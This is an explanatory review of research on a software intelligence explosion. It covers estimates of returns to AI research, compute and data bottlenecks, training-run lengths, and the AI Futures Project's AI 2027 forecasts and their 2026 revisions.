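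Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen if AI took over all research at one company. They imagined AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, r would fall a little with each doubling, until software reached a limit between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient as at the start.

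They based their guess of the distance to that limit partly on how efficiently people learn. They assumed the first AI of this kind would need 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain uses 10²⁴ as it grows up, so the AI could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning. Better data and learning methods might then multiply its efficiency by a further 10,000 to ten billion. They describe this estimate as massively uncertain, which seems right.

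| Progress at the recent rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, including progress from more and better chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and hold computing power fixed, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress.

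Over the first year or so, the size of the initial jump in the pace of progress could matter more than whether r is just above or just below 1. If every input to the formula takes its middle value, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which is a little over three years of total progress. The feedback loop raises the pace at most about a sixth above its level just after the initial eightfold jump, and r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. Starting with r = 0.9 instead of 1.2 would still produce a little over two years of progress in the first year. The size of the jump depends on how short of computing power for experiments AI researchers would be.

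In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give more direct evidence on language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include values well below 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want companies and researchers to run experiments to measure these returns.

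One problem is how to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. The estimate of r would be too low if the number of authors grew faster than the real research effort, and too high if it grew more slowly.

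Computing power also grew quickly during the years these estimates cover. Some ideas help mostly at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of the gains attributed to research may therefore have depended on new chips, which would make the estimates of r too high for a period when the supply of chips was fixed. The estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which lowers them. On balance, r seems somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but nobody has measured it well enough to rely on it.

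### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's numbers to estimate how fast progress could accelerate after AI took over all AI research. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The rest of the calculation follows from the growth equation:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31.
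2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. A tenfold pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine.
4. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes about 4.5 months.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months, or about a year and a half.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Reaching that point would require software quality to improve about 370-fold, far less than the 100,000-fold rise in the earlier example.

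The main reason for the difference is the value of λ. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since adding researchers shouldn't make each of them more productive. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is possible if people learn a lot from each other, but the value could also be an error from counting authors. If λ is 1 and r and the initial pace stay the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 21 months instead of 15 in the smooth version of the equation. (The smooth version gives 15 months for Chan and colleagues' values because it lets the pace rise during each doubling and doesn't round up to nine.) If λ is 0.6, it takes almost three years and a million-fold improvement.

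Chan and colleagues' calculation probably understates the initial speed of progress because it starts from today's pace. A company that had just automated all its research would probably get a large immediate speedup, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The calculation could also overstate later progress because it leaves out limits on computing power and data. Chan and colleagues present the result as what would happen if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year and a half is therefore a reasonable illustration of how strong the loop could be, but it is not their forecast.

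They add that economists have mostly tested such equations on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve much faster growth and far more researchers. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, however many AIs are available.

### Why infinite growth is unlikely

When r is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date. The curve rises towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Physical limits would stop real progress before then, but the asymptote still affects what people expect, because most of the growth comes in the last few months before it. Ord argued in August 2026 that a vertical asymptote is much harder to get than the equation suggests.

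Jones's equation multiplies powers of L and A, so growth is either exponential or slower, or it approaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations give results in between. If dA/dt were A × log(A), for instance, growth would be faster than any ordinary exponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord considers this a fairly narrow possibility, since a little extra duplicated effort would rule it out.

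A more familiar case is growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but would have no vertical asymptote, although someone could easily mistake these early months for the start of growth that does.

Ord's stronger objection is that improvement comes in rounds. Researchers must have an idea, test it, train a new system and put it to work before that system can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by that date is also finite.

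Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI designs chips, and each generation of chips makes the AI twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole series takes four years. When rounds shorten this way, the gain per round can even shrink, as long as the total keeps growing without limit.

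In the worked example with r = 1.5, A rose about 100,000-fold in 3.25 years. Suppose instead that improvements arrive only every three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, and that the first raises A by 41%, the same gain as three months at the initial pace. A then rises only about 1,400-fold in 3.25 years, but it still passes 100,000 a year later. The fixed delay keeps A from ever reaching infinity, but it gives a government only about one more year to prepare.

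Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing. A successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades to develop, while better training methods take months. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord therefore expects something like four phases:

- Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
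- AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and exponential growth continues at a much higher rate.
- Software approaches its limits and progress levels off.

Even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would be a more practical way to track an intelligence explosion than waiting for a reliable estimate of r. A measured r above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but it describes only the progress observed so far. Later progress depends on how r and the generation time change.

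### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. A larger A means that the same chips can run more AI researchers, but it doesn't mean that any of them is smarter. Ord says the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. If AI already does research as well as people, it could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the equation's predictions could be too low.

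Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that when more efficient training produces more capable AI, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since a company with a million mediocre researchers may still need a brilliant one.

Tadepalli (2026) raises the same objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

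An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no resources to do its own tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which holds back the whole effort. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same limited number of copies has to do all of it. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

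For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The calculation for capability takes more steps:

- METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software.
- Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people.
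- Research tasks depend on one another, so the remaining human work holds back everything else. Halving it raises the most that researchers and AI could achieve together almost sixfold.

Together these give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%.

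Tadepalli emphasises that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the evidence on efficiency is poor. One of the four sources implies that AI gets only about 9% more efficient a year, and another implies more than a threefold gain. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. AI companies could probably narrow this range considerably by publishing how quickly it is getting cheaper to run their models at a fixed level of performance.

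The capability figure has weaknesses too. Ord warns that the time horizon could rise without limit while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, because METR tests a fairly narrow range of computer tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Using that rate would raise the estimate of capability returns to about 5, but it would not change the estimate of efficiency returns, which is the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's draws.

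Tadepalli's model only partly answers Ord's objection. It no longer treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher, but it measures capability by the share of human research tasks that AI can do. If AI became far better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on a task AI could already do. (The AI Futures Project's model includes this skill separately, as research taste.) In Tadepalli's model, AI also never takes over the last of the human work. If it did, human work would no longer limit progress, and the outcome would again depend on the standard equation, with an r of about 1.07.

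## Whether computing power or other limits would stop the acceleration

The growth equation has only one input, research labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers could rise a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed the same. The extra researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one, or they might mostly wait for chips.

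### Replacing experiments with thought

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, a company uses about 2% more computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0, the company keeps computing power and researchers in a fixed ratio whatever they cost, because more of one is useless without more of the other.

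Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into the growth equation. They replaced labour L with a research effort F, which combines labour with experiment compute K, the computing power for testing research ideas:

F = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose both weights are one half, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 10. With σ = 2.58, s is about 0.61 and 10^0.61 is about 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising that to the power 1/s gives 4.6 times the research effort. With σ = 0, effort doesn't rise at all. The table gives the multiple of the original effort for these and other values.

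| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, a fixed supply of chips never halts the process, and progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find. (The exception would be if better software made new ideas easier to find, but then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.)

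Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case in the third row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. At that pace, a year of progress would take 12 days. So even if σ is somewhat below 1, which rules out endless acceleration, software could still advance enough in one year to be very dangerous.

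### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers in that period. If companies keep their costs down, σ is the slope of the line that relates their compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They based compute prices on the cost of renting chips.

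The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour a strong substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu also reasoned that as leading models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything about them, so in a second version they counted how many experiments of nearly the largest size a company could run. That version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

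The same facts can give both answers. Suppose a company's staff stays the same size while the price of a computation halves relative to wages, and the company responds by using six times as much computing power for research. Measured in computations, σ is log₂(6) ≈ 2.58, because use rose sixfold when the price halved. But suppose the company's largest training run also became six times as big. An experiment as big as the largest run now costs three times as much relative to wages, and the company runs exactly as many as before, so σ measured in these experiments is 0.

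The second estimate also depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI has since found that final training runs took up only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the true ratio changed over the decade, it could distort both estimates, and outsiders don't know whether it did. A constant ratio other than one third would leave the slope of the line unchanged.

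The baseline estimate is also less reliable than it looks. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

Both headline figures are hard to believe if taken literally. A σ of zero would mean that a laboratory would go no faster if its staff became twice as good at choosing experiments. A σ of 2.58 would mean that a thousand times as many researchers could do 330 times as much with the same chips, which is far outside the data. The true value could easily lie between them, on either side of 1.

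### An experiment to settle it

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then compare what the teams achieve. This would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

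Doubling the labour might be too small a change, though. In the formula with equal weights, twice the labour gives 1.47 times the effort if σ is 2.58 and 1.40 times if σ is 0.83. A real experiment could hardly tell these cases apart, even though only the second has a ceiling. With ten times the labour, the figures are 4.6 and 2.8. A company can multiply AI labour by ten or a hundred, so using it would make the experiment better as well as cheaper. The company would also have to repeat the test with models of several sizes, to see whether finding an improvement takes more compute as the models grow. That would show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth.

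### What small experiments reveal about large models

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. They say that if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion isn't possible. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. However, researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. If AI learned as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many.

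Chan and colleagues cite two well-known scaling laws as examples of such predictions. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model improves with size, data and training computation. The first, from 2020, recommended too little data for large models, partly because it was fitted to small ones. The second, from a different team in 2022, corrected it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 the correction reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. Extrapolation can therefore work, but its mistakes may stay hidden until someone trains a large model.

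Gundlach and colleagues also found that some improvements have little effect at small scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To trace this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed a small transformer's innovations one at a time. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including the switch to the transformer itself, by less than a factor of ten.

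Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design for language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the computation to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, this trend and the corrected scaling law together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

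Estimates of r may therefore be too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Its AI researchers might also test a design as important as the transformer on a small model, see little benefit and discard it. But this evidence is extrapolated a long way. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and the study leaves out everything invented since then. The company's fixed supply of chips would also still be enormous, so a new design that suited today's largest runs would deliver its full gain without waiting for more chips.

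Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that do more with small runs, as academic groups with few chips already do. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Nobody knows how much faster algorithms for small runs would improve if the whole industry worked on them.

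### Data

Even better algorithms need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are. Companies can train on the same data several times, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that no adequate theory yet explains how much a model gains from each repetition.

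The main way around the shortage is for AI to produce its own data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, which is slower, more expensive and often less conclusive.

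Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it did, and a study by Ho and others, which found that most new algorithms help models learn more from the data they have. If Millidge is right, some of the gains will be hard to repeat, because a company can remove the worst web pages from its training data only once. AI could still help build new training exercises, which companies are only beginning to learn how to do well.

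Limits on data seem more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics is more likely than one across all abilities. Slow feedback in a few fields could therefore delay superintelligence even while AI research accelerated.

### Tasks that resist automation

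Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how work that AI can't improve limits overall progress. In it, training has two necessary parts, each using half of the total computing power. If AI can improve only one part, then even cutting that part's computing use to zero would at most double overall efficiency, so progress would speed up briefly and then stall.

METR saw something like this in a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result is weak evidence about the best models now, because METR published it in July 2026 and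 the agents' curve comes from a single run.

One reply is that an explosion could happen even if some human work remains, as long as that work shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which automation can cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. However, that model lets AI improve hardware as well as software. Tadepalli's model covers only software but leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% of draws that end in an explosion all assume that chips for experiments never run short.

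No public list shows which tasks AI can't do and how much each one holds up the others. Anthropic has part of such a list. According to Tadepalli, it has sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals.

### Training runs of three months or more

The largest training runs already take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at about nine months because longer runs make little economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI also points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new methods would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

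Forethought replies that better algorithms could progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. This is true, but with a fixed number of chips, the company has to divide each gain between faster training and better models. If its algorithms become four times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in about three weeks instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get a model with four times the effective compute.

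Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could keep improving one model after its main training run instead of starting again. A company could also enlarge a trained model and continue training it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that the best method of this kind reduced computation by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations, and that the saving rose with scale. A saving of that size would cut a three-month run to about two months. But Davidson's 2023 forecast started from a run 30,000 times larger than the test, and nobody has shown that the saving keeps rising up to that scale.

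Long training runs would probably slow an explosion rather than prevent one, as in the earlier example with three-month rounds. It is harder to say how much progress companies can make between large runs, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on this.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop as a whole. They asked how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tasks that still require people, or a shortage of chips, would reduce this gain. They calculated that each point must raise productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

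The actual figure appeared to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, and the engineers probably overestimated the effect. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains had not yet reached the threshold but were likely approaching it.

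The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would then already have been strong enough if the engineers were right about their productivity. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much computation they have used to train each model since 2024, the figure Cunningham and colleagues most need to measure efficiency.

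## AI 2027 and its revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project has forecast when this feedback loop will happen and has revised its dates several times, first to later years and then to earlier ones. The forecasts began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its five authors have written most of the group's later forecasts: Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who has one of the best records in forecasting competitions. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wrote the story because many people talked about an AI takeover without working through what it would look like.

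AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. It also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The published version has one ending in which the AI race continues and another in which developers slow down.

AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, may still think there is a 70% chance that AGI comes after 2027. Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI, and the authors added a note about this in November 2025.

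### A century of research in a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the calculations behind the AI 2027 scenario. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. It then estimates how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up that work.

| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
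|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

To reach the superhuman coder milestone, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median human researcher.

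A simple calculation shows how 118 years of work can fit into less than one year. If the speedup climbs smoothly from 5 to 25 while AI does the first four years of work, those four years take about five months. The next 19 years of work take less than four months, and the last 95 take about two months. The last step has about 24 times as much work as the first, but its starting speedup is 50 times as large. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation drew the inputs from wide ranges and gave a median of about a year.

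Kokotajlo and Lifland initially guessed that a superhuman coder would make research go only five times as fast. It would write code perhaps 100 times as fast as people do, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the four-year estimate on several cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher. Otherwise, the missing skills might need only new training exercises, or much more computation, or a scientific advance that they thought would take humans years but not decades.

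The later estimates are much weaker. The 80% range for the time humans alone would need to complete the last stage ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The range for the date of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so the median of April 2028 is not very informative. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

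That month the AI Futures Project replaced two forecasts, one of takeoff and one of when coding would be fully automated, with a single three-stage model called the AI Futures Model.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizon to the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. It then delays the date to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and brings it forward to account for help from AI. It also allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

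The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. The missing skill is research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much the extra coding helps when chips for experiments are scarce.

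In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Additional coding help matters less and less because the company can run only a limited number of experiments, but better research taste makes each one more informative. The AI becomes a superintelligent AI researcher and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before it reaches superintelligence.

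The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding, makes each doubling of AI's research speedup take less time than the last. This is similar to returns to research effort above 1, but it concerns the quality of researchers' choices, whereas Davidson and Houlden mostly measured efficiency. Whether it happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

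With Lifland's median settings there is no taste-only singularity, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In the AI 2027 version, each took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the first four would take 16 months with the new settings and less than eight with the old ones. But Lifland was very uncertain about these settings. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of his simulations, and 17% of all his simulations were at least as fast as AI 2027. Superintelligence can also arrive fairly quickly without a taste-only singularity, because the company in the model can keep adding chips.

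The simulations gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and companies with abundant AI labour might turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

The model covers AI research in the most detail. It calculates general abilities from research ability, using what the AI Futures Project calls a very rough translation. The forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence are therefore less reliable than those for the Automated Coder, although the website shows all three in the same kind of chart.

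### A delay of three to five years

The new model also put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031.

About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even as ideas became harder to find. It also overestimated the speedup from AI systems that were partway to a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. New estimates of the time horizon trend added about a year, slower expected growth in chips and staff added another,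 and including experiment compute added the remaining year.

Most of the delay came from correcting the model, which the AI Futures Project said changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Lifland had suspected that the old model had problems like these, so he used 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. In December 2025 he again allowed for unknown mistakes, moving his median for the Automated Coder from the new model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The evidence since then has so far favored an earlier date.

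### The updates of 2026

The next table gives the dates that the forecasters published in 2026, after their own adjustments. The last three rows are for later milestones, so they can't be compared directly with the rows above.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder, median | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April | Automated Coder, median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
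| August | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August | Automated Coder, 80% range | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | | |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
| November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 (whole group) | 35–65% before 2028 (whole group) | 35–65% before 2028 (whole group) |

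*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had improved its tests, and new models were continuing the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months, and Lifland four and a half. Their median forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

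One reason was more subjective. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three working years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered the required task length to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He may well have been right to lower the requirement, but nobody can measure how long the tasks need to be.

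In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on the time horizon. They said it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

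They preferred coding uplift and explained it with a simple calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The answer changes a good deal with other plausible inputs:

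| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 5 months | September 2027 |

METR thought its study understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstated it. The growth rate is uncertain too. In METR's (2026) survey, people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The excess over 1 therefore doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2029. But the same people expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027, which is much slower growth. Value of work also isn't quite the same as coding speed.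 METR's own staff, who know how easily people overestimate AI's help, gave the lowest answers of any group.

The revenue method is based on the observation that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder, and allowed for revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

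Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the time horizon, uplift and revenue, which he took as a reason to be a little more confident. It is a fairly weak reason, since he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs.

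The August version also corrected an error that had made takeoff too fast. Earlier versions assumed that a company could use better algorithms immediately, without taking time to train a new model with them. Halstead suspected that other such delays were still missing, so in a quarter of his simulations he made takeoff to Top-Expert-Dominating AI last at least six months. All three said that their dates assume developers go as fast as technically feasible.

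### Keeping only the simulations that fit

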